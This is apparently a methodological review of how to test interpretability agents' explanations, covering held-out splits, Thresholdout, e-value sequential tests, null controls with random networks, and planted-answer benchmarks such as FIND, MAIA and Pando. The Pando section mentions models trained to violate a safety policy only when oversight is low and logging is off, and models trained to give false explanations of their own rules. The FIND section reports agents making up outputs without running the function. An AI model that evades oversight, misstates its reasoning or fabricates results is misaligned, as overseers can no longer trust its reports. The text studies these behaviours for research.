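Paraphrasing the passages behind an explanation doesn't produce an independent test of it. Suppose the explanation "French text about computers" is based on five passages, four of them about computers, and a program paraphrases each one ten times to make a test set of 50. No sentence appears in both sets, but 80 percent of the test passages are still about computers, so the explanation scores 80 percent. If only 40 percent of new French passages were about computers, it would score 40 percent on those.

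Shared templates cause a similar problem. An agent might write 100 prompts by filling in five templates, such as "a ___ waiting at a station", 20 times each. If the unit responds to stations, all 20 of those prompts can give the same misleading result. When g inputs share each template, and the results within a template have a correlation of r, n inputs are worth about

n / (1 + (g − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 20 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 prompts are worth fewer than ten.

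A shared image generator is harder to deal with, because two separately drawn batches of images can still share the generator's biases, such as the one towards men in ties that SAIA's developers noticed. An explanation can do equally well on both batches and still be wrong, and more images from that generator will not help. The researcher needs a different generator or, better, real photographs.

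### Splitting by source or topic

The safest way to prevent these overlaps is to assign whole sources to one set or the other. An agent could explore text from some websites and books, and the researcher could test its explanation on text from others. If nobody recorded the sources, the researcher can split by topic. For generated inputs, each template and everything made from it should stay in one set, and a different person or model should write the test prompts without seeing the agent's prompts.

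Kassraian-Fard and colleagues describe the equivalent in brain imaging, where the test set comes from a hospital or laboratory that supplied none of the training data. They also report that earlier classifiers for autism were roughly 80 percent accurate on scans from one site, but about 60 percent accurate on scans from many.

Some of that drop comes from differences in scanners and patients between sites rather than from overfitting. When Kassraian-Fard and colleagues rescaled the data within each site, the accuracy of their best classifier rose from 63 to 68 percent. Similarly, an explanation may score lower on a new source because it fitted accidents of the old one, or because the unit behaves differently on the new one. Researchers can separate these possibilities by also reserving some inputs from the old sources. A drop on those inputs shows how much the original score was inflated,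 and any further drop on the new source shows how far the explanation fails to carry over.

Splitting by source has other drawbacks. The number of sources matters more than the number of inputs, so 1,000 passages from two websites still give an uncertain estimate of how an explanation would do on a third. A unit that activates in only one source may have no activations left for the test. If all the pictures of dogs end up in the test set, an agent studying the trains-or-dogs unit is unlikely to discover that the unit responds to dogs. Its explanation deserves a low score because it is incomplete, but that score is a poor measure of the agent's skill. It is therefore better to hold out many small topics than a few large ones.

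### More than one look at the test set

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the ideal as keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. A folder that the agent can open does not meet this standard, so the agent should submit its final explanation to a separate program, and only that program should have access to the test inputs.

A disappointing result tempts people to revise the explanation and test it again. If they had listed their explanations in advance, they could simply correct for the number of tests. It is harder to correct for an adaptive analysis, in which each new explanation depends on how the earlier ones did.

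Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that using test data to choose a classifier's attributes can greatly inflate its measured accuracy, even when the test set is large. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Their simulated analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label was large enough, and had the same sign, in both sets. The analyst then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, which scored over 63 percent on the test set although its true accuracy was 50 percent. The analyst had used the test set only to double-check the attributes, but each check revealed a little about the test data, and the classifier combined that information.

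They also designed a method called Thresholdout that allows a test set to be used many times. For an interpreter agent it would work like this:

1. The agent submits an explanation, and a separate program calculates its average score on the exploration inputs and on the protected test inputs.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds some random noise, it returns only the exploration average.
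3. If they differ by more, it returns the test average with random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

If an agent's explanation holds up, the agent learns only that the two averages are close. The noise hides the influence of any single test input. This idea comes from differential privacy, which lets researchers publish statistics about people without revealing any one person's data.

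Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every answer will be within a chosen margin of the true value until overfitted explanations use up the budget. The test set size required for this guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of explanations. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When 20 of the attributes were related to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

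The guarantee is useful for thousands of looks at the test data, but not very useful for ten. If a researcher wants answers within 10 percentage points of the truth, with 95 percent confidence, for ten explanations and a budget of one, the theorem requires about a million test inputs. Drawing a fresh test set of about 300 inputs for each explanation gives the same assurance with 3,000 in total. Dwork and colleagues state that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they used less demanding ones in their experiments. Still, a fresh set for each look is the better choice when new inputs are easy to get.

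If new inputs are scarce, the researcher can limit what the agent learns from each test. Dwork and colleagues analyse a second method, SparseValidate, that returns only yes or no. Suppose an agent may test up to three explanations on the same 20 inputs, learns only whether each one passed, and stops at the first pass. If the pass mark is 15 correct, a useless explanation has a 2.1 percent chance of passing. The agent can reach its second attempt only after one failure and its third only after two, so each attempt adds at most 2.1 percentage points, and the total chance of a false pass is at most 6.2 percent. Raising the pass mark to 16 lowers this limit to 1.8 percent. The calculation does not hold if the agent also sees which inputs it got wrong, as SAIA does after a failed round.

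### Sequential tests with e-values

Another approach gathers new evidence until there is enough to decide. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system of language-model agents that does this for scientific hypotheses such as "this gene regulates that molecule". A design agent proposes an experiment that could refute the null hypothesis, here that the gene has no such effect. A relevance checker rejects experiments that are too weakly related to the hypothesis. An execution agent then analyses the data and calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect.

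The design agent sees the hypothesis, the earlier tests with their p-values, and the names of the rows and columns in each data table. It does not see the values in the tables, so it cannot choose a test based on how promising they look.

POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that cannot be negative and that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The formula is

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

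where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. POPPER multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate it is willing to tolerate. With α = 0.1, the product has to reach 10.

In one run on the gene ZAP70, the first test had a p-value of 1, which reduced the evidence from its starting value of 1 to 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088 and raised the evidence to 2.67. The third gave no p-value. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047 and brought the evidence to 30.78, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

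The method works like a series of fair bets. If the null hypothesis is true, no betting strategy increases the stake on average, no matter what the agent tests next or when it stops. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a one-in-ten chance of reaching 10. The chance of wrongly accepting a hypothesis is therefore at most α.

This guarantee depends on three assumptions. Each test must follow from the hypothesis, meaning that its null hypothesis is true whenever the main null hypothesis is. Each e-value must be valid given all the information the agents already have, including from training. The decision to stop may depend only on evidence already collected. Huang and colleagues checked the error rate by shuffling the columns of their data, which made the null hypotheses true. The table shows how often each method accepted a false hypothesis when the target error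 rate was 10 percent. DiscoveryBench is a collection of hypotheses from published research, and the table's other two columns concern genes that regulate immune molecules.

| Method | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

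Fisher's method assumes that the p-values are independent, and it does not allow for stopping when the result looks good. The high error rates without the relevance checker show that e-values cannot compensate for irrelevant tests. The error rate also depends on the language model. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024, it was 78 percent on the interleukin-2 hypotheses. The proof is sound, but it applies only if the agents meet its assumptions. Strict error control also makes POPPER miss true hypotheses, and it accepted only about 60 percent of them.

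A researcher can also use e-values to test whether an explanation of a unit has accuracy above some level c. For each new test input, the researcher multiplies the evidence by q/c if the explanation predicts correctly and by (1 − q)/(1 − c) if it doesn't, where q is a guess at the true accuracy that is higher than c. If the accuracy is c or less, the evidence does not grow on average. With c = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the factors are 1.6 and 0.4, and 16 correct predictions out of 20 bring the evidence to about 47. That is well above the 20 needed for an error rate of 5 percent, but it shows only that the explanation is better than guessing. To support a claim of at least 70 percent accuracy, the researcher has to set c to 0.7, and the same 20 results would then give evidence of only about 1.7.

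POPPER keeps the hypothesis fixed and varies the tests, whereas an interpreter agent also changes the hypothesis. Evidence for the explanation "trains" does not count towards "trains and dogs", so the researcher has to reset the evidence level to 1 after every revision and test on new inputs. Each restart gives a false explanation another chance to pass. With up to five explanations, each one must reach an evidence level of 100 instead of 20 to keep the total error rate at 5 percent.

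### Test-set reuse in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have for years broken the rule that test data should be set aside until the final evaluation, apparently without much harm. Thousands of papers tested image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that Recht and colleagues tested such classifiers on newly collected images in 2019 and found that the classifiers' ranking was very similar to the old one.

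In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied over one hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors could test their models repeatedly on one set of data, which determined a public ranking, while a separate set, used only once, determined the final ranking. Comparing results on the two sets showed little evidence of substantial overfitting.

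This is strong evidence that reusing a test set does not always ruin it, but a stable ranking is weaker evidence about the scores themselves, because inflating every score by the same amount would leave the order unchanged. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) also notes that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every compared model on the test set. Reuse can still do harm in some settings. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found some overfitting of this kind in about 40 percent of the automated searches for good model settings that it examined.

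The good news may not carry over to interpreter agents, mainly because their test sets are much smaller than those in large competitions. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains that the error of a score shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples, and that machine learning test sets typically have at least ten thousand. With 10,000 examples and an accuracy of 50 percent, the standard error is half a percentage point, and the best of 100 equally good models would appear only about 1.3 points better than it is. With 20 images, the standard error is 11 points, which is why the best of the ten useless explanations looked so much better than it was.

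Agents may also learn more each time they look at the test data, because the activations for individual inputs give them much more information than a single overall score would. Their predictions are often just yes or no, which may make overfitting easier. Theoretical work cited in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* finds that overfitting through reuse of test data is harder when there are many possible answers.

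An agent's explanation is a short phrase, so it can't fit the chance features of a test set as closely as a classifier with millions of parameters can. An agent that tried a handful of short explanations on several thousand fixed natural inputs, and saw only the overall scores, would probably overfit very little. But these agents rarely work that way. SAIA tests each conclusion on 20 images, and InterpAgent uses 12 prompts of each kind.

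### Experiments in which an algorithm chooses the stimuli

Some neuroscientists now let an algorithm choose what a person sees or hears in the scanner, based on the brain's responses so far. In *The Automatic Neuroscientist*, Lorenz, Monti and colleagues (2016) had a program search for the combination of video and sound that best activated one brain area while keeping activity in another low. After each block of stimuli, the program used the brain's response to choose what to present next.

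Before the experiment, the researchers fixed a set of 100 combinations of video and sound. The video ranged from a black screen to a busy street scene, and the sound from silence to a spoken sentence. The researchers also used earlier research to predict which combination would work best. For example, they expected the street scene with no sound to be best for activating the visual area and quietening the auditory one. The search settled on the predicted combination in 11 of 14 runs, each in less than ten minutes.

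They then scanned five new people, using a different algorithm and 361 combinations. They had tuned the algorithm's settings on data from the first study and kept them fixed for every run in the second. This avoids the problem of adjusting an agent on the same units that developers later report. The prediction also came from outside the loop, so there was evidence that the program had found the right stimulus besides its own success at raising a response. But the test only shows that the search works where the answer is already known, so an unexpected answer could still be wrong.

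The more recent toolbox *AutoNeuro* is designed for experiments of this kind. Its developers see a risk that researchers in conventional studies can adjust their hypotheses to fit the finished data. In a closed-loop study, researchers must write the analysis before the scan starts, which limits that freedom. But the data from the loop are still not independent of the stimulus it selects, so a new discovery needs a separate test.

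In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on explanations in words. Three people listened to 20 hours of stories in a scanner, and the researchers trained a model for each voxel to predict its response to language. They looked for the short phrases with the highest predicted responses and had a language model summarise them in an explanation such as "food preparation". The language model also wrote sentences to fit each explanation, and the researchers checked that the voxel's model predicted a high response to them.

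That check resembles an agent's in-loop score, because the predictive model had also supplied the phrases behind the explanation. The researchers therefore tested the explanations with new brain scans. They chose 17 voxels for each person, had the language model write stories in which each paragraph matched one voxel's explanation, and scanned the person again while they read the stories. Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more strongly to their matching paragraph than to the other paragraphs on average.

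This is clearly better than chance, but it does not mean that 80 percent of the explanations were right, because even a useless explanation would produce a higher response about half the time. If correct explanations always produced a higher response, 41 successes would correspond to about 31 correct explanations. The average increase was also modest, at 0.2 standard deviations, compared with the 0.4 to 0.7 that the researchers estimated was possible for most voxels.

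A larger search gave more mixed results. Antonello and colleagues generated explanations for hundreds of small regions at the front of the brain and kept the regions whose explanations stayed stable when they changed the underlying language model. In new scans, 47 of the 73 remaining regions in one person responded significantly to text that matched their explanations, but only 21 of 128 did in another. Some of the failures may reflect noisy scans rather than wrong explanations.

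The researchers also asked why some single voxels had failed. The paragraphs fitted their explanations, and the predictive models generally gave high values for these paragraphs. The researchers concluded that most of the failures must come from limitations of the predictive models, which a check against those same models could not have revealed.

New scans also showed that some explanations were less specific than they seemed. Three regions known to respond to places had separate explanations, but the text written for any one of them activated all three. The researchers then looked for explanations whose text would activate only one region. This worked for two regions, one of which responded selectively to the names of locations. The text for the third, about spatial positions and directions, still activated all three.

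Positive testing is still limited even when the scans are independent. Antonello and colleagues point out that a successful explanation may describe only one of several things that activate a voxel.

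## Testing the pipeline where the right answer is known

A held-out test set measures how well one explanation predicts one unit. It does not show what score the pipeline would produce if there were nothing to explain, or how often the pipeline misses a rule that exists. To measure these, researchers have to run the pipeline on cases where they know the right answer.

In a *null control*, researchers run the whole pipeline, including selection and revision, on a case that contains nothing to explain. The scores are the baseline that a real score must beat. In a *planted-answer test*, researchers build a unit or model that follows a known rule and check whether the pipeline finds it. They need both tests because an agent that always reported finding nothing would pass every null control but fail every planted-answer test.

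### The dead salmon

The best-known null control comes from brain imaging. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts how Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner in 2009 and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis common at the time found voxels that seemed to respond to the emotional content.

The analysis had not corrected for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 40,000 voxels at p < 0.001, about 40 will pass even if the data are pure noise. Omitting the correction is a different error from circular analysis, though both come from searching through many voxels. The correction would have removed the false positives in the salmon scan, but it would not have fixed the brain-personality correlations that Vul and colleagues criticised, because a voxel can pass a corrected threshold and still have an exaggerated correlation.

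*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a neural network. The researchers took the language model BERT, replaced its learned weights with random numbers, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Without a correction for multiple tests, several measures of the network's internal state correlated significantly with whether a review was positive. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the internal state, predicted the sentiment better than guessing. The correction removes the correlations, but other effects are harder to dismiss because they are well above chance, even though they are no larger than in a random network.

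### Running a null control

For an interpreter agent, the procedure has four steps:

1. Make a null case, either by shuffling a unit's activations across inputs or by replacing the target model with a randomly initialised copy, which has the same architecture but has learned nothing.
2. Run the agent unchanged, with the same way of choosing units, the same number of rounds, the same stopping rule and the same scorer.
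3. Repeat this many times and keep every score.
4. Compare the distribution of null scores with the distribution of real ones.

For a single real score, the comparison gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real score) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of null runs. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 null runs are just enough to get below 0.05.

The example of the ten useless explanations, each tested on 20 images, shows why the control has to include the selection step. A score of 15 looks impressive for a single explanation, but the best of ten reaches it in about 19 percent of null runs. The real score must be at least 17 for fewer than 5 percent of null runs to match it.

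Subtracting the null average from real scores can overcorrect them, because selection inflates a score much less when one candidate is far better than the others.

Keeping the pipeline unchanged also means handling failed runs the way the researchers do. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA on 100 neurons in each of two image models. MAIA produced no description at first for about 10 neurons in one model and 20 in the other, so the researchers reran those. Rerunning is reasonable for real neurons, but on a null case "no description" is the right answer. A control that left out the second attempt would make the pipeline look more cautious than it is.

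Those runs cost about $65 for one model and $116 for the other, or roughly $1 per neuron. Twenty null runs would then cost around $20, and researchers can compare many real units with the same set.

### Shuffled activations and random networks

Shuffling breaks every connection between the inputs and the activations, so an explanation can be right only by chance. If shuffled units still get high scores, the pipeline is producing those scores, perhaps by selecting candidates that fit by chance or by letting test data leak into the search. In a similar control, Kriegeskorte and colleagues replaced brain data with random numbers and still got over 90 percent accuracy. On a properly held-out test set, shuffled units should score at chance.

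This control needs a small change when the agent writes its own inputs, because a new image has no recorded activation. The researcher can answer each new input with an activation drawn at random from the unit's real ones, and return the same value if the agent repeats the input. One weakness is that two nearly identical images will get unrelated activations. A capable agent may notice that the results make no sense and give up, which it would not do with a real unit that was just hard to explain.

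A randomly initialised network responds to similar inputs in similar ways, and some of its units respond reliably to particular words. An explanation that names such a word is correct and should score highly. Comparing a trained network with shuffled activations therefore shows whether the pipeline has found any real pattern, while comparing it with a random network shows whether what the pipeline found depends on training.

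*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained sentiment probes on every layer of the normal BERT model and of 100 randomly initialised copies, using 1,000 sentences. The probes on the normal model did much better than guessing at every layer, so they would also have beaten a control with shuffled labels, where a probe can only guess. But at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech did better, but only those on the middle layers beat the random networks.

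The other layers can still contain information about grammar, because the words themselves carry much of it and it survives a pass through random layers. To claim that the model *computes* something, a researcher has to show an increase over what was already in the input.

How much of the network to randomise depends on the claim being tested. In a test on the language model Pythia-160M, the researchers kept the learned embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token, and randomised only the layers after them. Probes on the embeddings of place names explained about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Probes on the last random layer explained about 38 percent, clearly less than probes on the trained model's final layers. If the researchers had randomised the embeddings too, they could not have separated the information already in the embeddings from what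 the later layers added.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-network control to the standard explain-and-score pipeline. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on the normal models and on three randomised kinds:

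- models with every parameter replaced by random numbers of similar size
- models with everything except the embeddings replaced
- the models as they were before any training

As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding in the normal model with fresh random noise, so the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared. For each autoencoder, a language model explained 100 randomly chosen features and then took the fuzzing and detection tests. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the scorer ranks a random activating example above a random non-activating one, where 0.5 is chance.

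In the largest model, results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The pipeline therefore gives high scores to features of networks that have learned nothing, as long as the same word always produces the same input, but not to the noise control. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models.

When the result came out, several people in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argued that it revealed a fault in the scoring rather than in the autoencoders. Many features of random networks activate on a single token, which is the easiest kind of pattern to describe and predict. One contributor quoted a control from Anthropic's 2023 work on sparse autoencoders, in which a random one-layer model also had many single-token features. The Anthropic researchers could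 not make sense of most of its other features and concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone provides.

Heap and colleagues largely agree. They measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. This spread grew in later layers of trained models but stayed low in randomised ones. Some features of the trained models activated on many different tokens and still had high scores, while features of the randomised models generally did not do both. They say they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models, only that the average score does not show it.

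The published features suggest that the explanations were sometimes poor even for easy patterns. One feature of a randomised model activated on the letters "lat" in words such as "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". Its explanation began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", which misses the pattern. Another feature activated on "papers", and its explanation named that word.

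The random-network result is no objection to the claim only that a feature responds to "papers", because that claim is true. The result is a serious problem if someone cites the explanation's score as evidence that the model has learned a concept. The best single-token rule for the same feature would be a useful extra baseline. An explanation such as "academic writing" should predict new activations better than "the word papers" does.

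### Randomising the autoencoder instead

A feature also depends on the autoencoder that defines it, and researchers can randomise the autoencoder without changing the target model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and were about as good for editing what the model knows (0.73 against 0.72).

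These baselines are only partly random. In one, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction can meet that limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In another, the directions were fixed, but the autoencoder could still learn when to activate each feature. The most relevant baseline for explanations of what activates a feature is the one that fixes the encoder, which determines when each feature activates. Even that baseline uses a trained target model, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found that random directions in BERT often seem meaningful.

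Korznikov and colleagues therefore also ran a planted-answer test. They generated artificial data by adding together a few of 3,200 known features at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder to recover the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71 percent of the variance in the data. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Explained variance alone would not have shown a researcher that most of the features were missing.

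Researchers can test a metric in the same way. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited a standard set of benchmarks, using artificial autoencoders of known quality among other checks, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of the set's metrics.

### Explanations that beat the null and are still wrong

The label "trains" for a unit that responds to trains or dogs would easily beat both shuffled activations and a random network. A null control can rule out a score that reflects nothing about the unit, but many wrong explanations are partly right and would pass it.

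*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deeper problem. A question is *identifiable* if the evidence allows only one best answer. Several explanations of the trains-or-dogs unit fitted the pictures of trains equally well, so those pictures alone could not identify the right one. The paper recommends reporting all such explanations until someone tests inputs that distinguish between them.

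The paper also answers the objection that interpretability needs better methods, not more statistics. It replies that many of the better methods, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is fair, but researchers still had to invent those remedies for each method, and a general framework would not have supplied them automatically. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. That exemption covers an agent's early rounds but not its reported score.

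### FIND: functions with known rules

*FIND*, the benchmark that introduced interpreter agents, is also the largest test of them on functions built to have known answers. It has more than 2,000 functions. Half work on numbers, and most of the rest change strings of letters, for example by reversing them. Another group imitates units in a language model. Some of these respond to one concept, such as winter sports, or to either of two. Others map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital, sometimes with an exception for one region.

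The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. It often missed exceptions that covered a small part of the inputs, even though its instructions for numeric functions included a warning that there might be one. Agents built on the weaker Llama 2 often made up a function's output without running it. A reader of the final description might never notice this, but a planted-answer test exposes it immediately. The models date from 2023, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current agents, but the kinds of failure are still worth testing for.

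Schwettmann and colleagues also tested the agent when it started with ten exemplar inputs and their outputs, two related to the function and eight unrelated. The table shows the results for GPT-4. To score a description, a separate language model used it to pick the function's real input, or input and output, from three options, so guessing would score about 0.33.

| Method | Concepts | Relations |
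|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Exemplars only | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Exemplars, then experiments | 0.89 | 0.92 |

For concepts, exemplars greatly improved the results, and adding the agent's own experiments gave no measurable further improvement. This fits the observation that agents without exemplars start with common words and may never reach a narrow concept. For relations, exemplars alone did slightly worse than experiments alone, but using both did much better than either. Rott Shaham and colleagues similarly found that MAIA did best on image models when it had both exemplars and images it generated itself.

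But the exemplars in *FIND* were unusually helpful. They came from lists written for each function by people who knew the answer, so the two related words were good examples of the concept. A real unit's exemplars are not guaranteed to be good examples and could all show trains.

The scoring is also lenient towards incomplete descriptions. For a relation with an exception, two of the ten test cases came from the region where the exception applies. An agent that never noticed the exception could still get the other eight right.

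### MAIA's synthetic neurons

Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons that respond to images. Each neuron uses one program to find objects that match a text description and another to outline them. Its activation is the first program's confidence that the object is there. Some neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes, and some to either of two, such as trains or instruments. Others respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

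MAIA and the older system MILAN described these neurons, and human experts described only a quarter of them. Judges recruited online then saw a neuron's true label with two of the descriptions and chose the better match. For the label "tail", a judge might choose between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals".

The judges preferred MAIA to MILAN in 73 percent of comparisons, the experts to MILAN in 83 percent, and MAIA to the experts in 53 percent. Rott Shaham and colleagues report very narrow margins of error, but more judgements about the same neurons cannot show how MAIA would do on different ones. With only about 21 neurons (a quarter of 85), the 53 percent result is best read as a tie.

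This comparison avoids the circularity of MAIA's other evaluation, where the test images came from the competing descriptions. Here the true label existed before any of the systems ran, and none of them had access to it. But a forced choice shows only which description is closer to the truth. If the true label is "trains or instruments", and MAIA's description is "trains" while the other is "metal objects", the judges will probably choose "trains", and MAIA would get full credit even though it missed the instruments.

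### Pando: predicting held-out decisions

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues scored predictions instead of wording. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each input listed ten facts about, say, a car for sale, and the rule was a decision tree that used one to four of them. Other models decided whether to violate a safety policy, and one might output yes only when oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70.

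The interpreter, GPT-5.1, saw ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's decisions, and in some versions also the output of one interpretability tool. It wrote a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other inputs. The interpreter chose neither the examples nor the test inputs, so it could not make the test easier. For the same reason, *Pando* does not measure how well an agent designs experiments.

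The table shows accuracy on held-out decisions for models that were not trained to explain themselves. The most useful tool was relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the decision.

| Method | 1 fact | 2 facts | 3 facts | 4 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 94.4% | 83.9% | 64.5% | 57.2% |
| Examples and relevance patching | 96.6% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% |
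| Copying the most similar example | 72.8% | 67.4% | 61.1% | 59.0% |

With four facts, the rule that GPT-5.1 wrote from the examples alone predicted no better than copying the decision from the most similar example. This baseline is worth including in any test of an explanation because it shows whether the explanation adds anything to the raw data.

Relevance patching was better at showing which facts mattered than at improving predictions. With four facts, it raised the F1 score for naming the right ones from 34 to 57 percent, but prediction accuracy rose by less than four percentage points. Knowing that a decision depends on price doesn't help much in predicting it without knowing the price at which it changes. A judge who compared only the wording might therefore rate an explanation highly even though it predicts badly.

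Zhong and colleagues also tested whether an interpreter could succeed just by asking the model for its rule. When they had trained models to explain their rules truthfully, an interpreter that read those explanations reached 82 percent accuracy, more than with any tool that examined the model's internals. When they had trained the models to give a false explanation, it reached 73 percent, slightly less than with the examples alone. Tools based on sparse autoencoders made almost no difference in either case. A tool tested only on truthful models could easily get credit for finding a rule that the interpreter could have learned by asking the model.

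*Pando* also includes a small test of the developers' tuning. A coding agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 versions of the interpreter on the car models. Its best version beat relevance patching by 2.0 percentage points on those models, by 1.4 on the other scenarios and by 0.8 on models with false explanations. This decline is what one would expect from overfitting, but all three gains are within the margins of error.

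### Are planted rules too easy?

The main objection to planted answers is that people write them, so they cover only concepts people can put into words. *FIND*'s concepts come from the categories of a public database. MAIA's come from human descriptions of real neurons, and its developers kept only concepts simple enough for an object detector to find. SAIA's planted dependencies are just as easy to name. A real unit might respond to a mixture that has no name and perhaps no accurate short description. An agent that is good at guessing what a person would plant could do well on every planted test.

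The objection is sound when a method succeeds on a planted test, but it applies less when the method fails. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their decision trees are unrealistic, and argue that a method that struggles under such favourable conditions is unlikely to cope with harder ones. This is usually right, but a planted test can also be hard for reasons unrelated to real units. A tree that uses four facts has 16 endpoints, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them. Failure to recover the whole rule then mostly reflects the shortage of examples, and an agent that could choose its own examples might do much better.

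The labels treated as correct answers can also be wrong. In *FIND*, a language model implements the concept functions, and it does not follow its instructions perfectly. Words that people had associated with a concept scored 0.85 on average, where 1 would be ideal, and unrelated words scored 0.08. An agent that reports an odd exception may therefore be describing the function more accurately than the label does.

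Success on planted rules shows that the pipeline can find rules of that kind, with that many inputs, when they exist. It does not show that the next real unit follows such a rule. But researchers can use the error rates for each kind of rule to interpret results on real units. As an illustration, suppose that 30 percent of real units respond to two unrelated things and the rest to one. In planted tests, the pipeline names both things for only 20 percent of the two-concept units and names just one for the others, while it always gives a single concept for one-concept units. If it then gives a single concept for a real unit, the probability that the unit actually responds to two is

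(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.26

or about 26 percent. This is hardly lower than the 30 percent the researcher started with, so the answer "trains" is almost no evidence against dogs. If the pipeline had found both concepts in 90 percent of planted cases, the probability would be about 4 percent. The calculation assumes that the pipeline does as well on real two-concept units as on planted ones. If real units are harder, 4 percent is too optimistic.

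Researchers can also make planted tests less tidy by having a unit respond weakly to one concept and strongly to another, or by making one concept so rare that it seldom appears among the exemplars. They can also build a unit that activates on 50 words picked at random from a dictionary. Its behaviour is repeatable, but the only accurate explanation is the list itself, so the agent should report that no short description fits.

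## Keeping the scorer independent of the agent

No language model can have read about a rule that researchers invent and plant themselves. Real units have no planted rule, so researchers often score an explanation by having a language model predict activations from it, or by comparing it with an explanation that people have published. Either score can be circular even if nobody has altered the test inputs, because the agent and the scorer can agree for reasons unrelated to the unit.

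Suppose an agent sees a unit respond to trains and labels the unit "transport". The scorer is another copy of the same model and also takes "transport" to mean mainly trains, so it predicts high activations for trains and low ones for bicycles. The label scores well, but it would mislead anyone who gave the word its ordinary meaning.

The training data of both the agent and the scorer may also include the published answer, or the agent may have reworded its explanation until this particular scorer gave it a high score. New test inputs don't help with any of these problems, because they don't change the scorer's biases or what it learned in training.

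### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six circuits that people had already analysed. The earlier researchers had sorted each circuit's components into clusters and described what each cluster does.

| Task | Target model | Components | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| The same task | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
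| Give an end year later than the start year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Complete an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Give the colour of an object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Say what is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

(An MLP is a block of neurons within one layer.)

The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, examined each component separately and wrote a description of its role. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions. The judge, GPT-5, matched each description to the closest published cluster. Haklay and colleagues ran the analysis three times per task and the grouping five times per analysis, with 6,382 tool calls in all.

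For comparison, they gave Claude the results of a fixed set of experiments and had it describe each component in one pass. Both systems' explanations came fairly close to the published ones but didn't match them consistently, and the agent did no better overall than the one-pass baseline.

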